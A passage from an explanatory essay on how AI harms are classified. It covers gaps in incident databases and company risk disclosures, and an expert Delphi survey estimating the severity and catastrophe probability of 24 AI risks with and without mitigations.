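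One study sorted 1,901 incidents by kind of harm and compared them with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. The companies had disclosed the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to things like news, democracy and the distribution of power. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and its parent company's filings contained no matching warning before or after. The grid would have missed this difference in disclosure, because many harms in both groups would count as accidents.

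Even a complete count by intent would need careful interpretation. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that the OECD's monitor works from news reports and sometimes treats several events as one story, and that people underreport harm from AI in general. Fraud victims have a reason to complain, whereas gradual disempowerment would never appear as an incident because it doesn't happen on any particular day. The way a database defines an entry could therefore make structural harm look rare.

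Short entries also leave out causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes two vehicle collisions with similar injuries and the same technical fault. A database would put them in the same class, even though different events on the road triggered them. An entry for the Tempe crash that read "collision, one death, perception failure" would be accurate but would omit Uber's decision to remove the second person from the car.

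### Probability and severity

None of these classes measures how likely a harm is or how bad it would be. "Malfunction" covers both a chatbot that invents a reference and a system that wipes out humanity. The grid's long-term row gives some indication of severity, but only because people tend to put the harms they fear most there.

To try to fill this gap, the Repository's team surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the same 24 kinds of risk (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. For each risk in their own field, experts divided probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion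 in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
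|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The severity scores are almost identical, so the order means little, but the five risks span every kind of intent. Weapons and cyberattacks are deliberate, false information, as the survey defined it, is inadvertent, and competitive dynamics are structural. Dangerous capabilities could do harm through misuse, misalignment or simple failure, and Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could be classified under either dangerous capabilities or weapons. A government that worked only on accidents or only on misuse would miss several of the experts' worst cases.

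The probabilities require more caution. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability, and they point out that the catastrophes are probably correlated. One AI-designed pandemic, for example, could count under several headings. Treating the 18 risks as independent would put the chance of avoiding all of them at no more than 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 15%, but the experts did not claim anything so alarming.

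The threshold for a catastrophe is also uneven. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage but was far less severe than a million deaths, and different experts may have had different thresholds in mind. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, around 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, so the definition is worth checking before repeating any of these percentages. The survey also came before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed some experts' minds.

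The team's website plots every risk by severity and likelihood, with a line from each risk's position under business as usual to its position after mitigation (MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View*). This is close to the chart that Sætra and Danaher recommended, and the lines may be its most useful part. Experts expected modest measures to more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics, which is encouraging for a risk that no single company can remove. They may have assumed a lot of cooperation, though, because the scenario doesn't specify how organisations and governments make the effort, so each expert had to imagine it.
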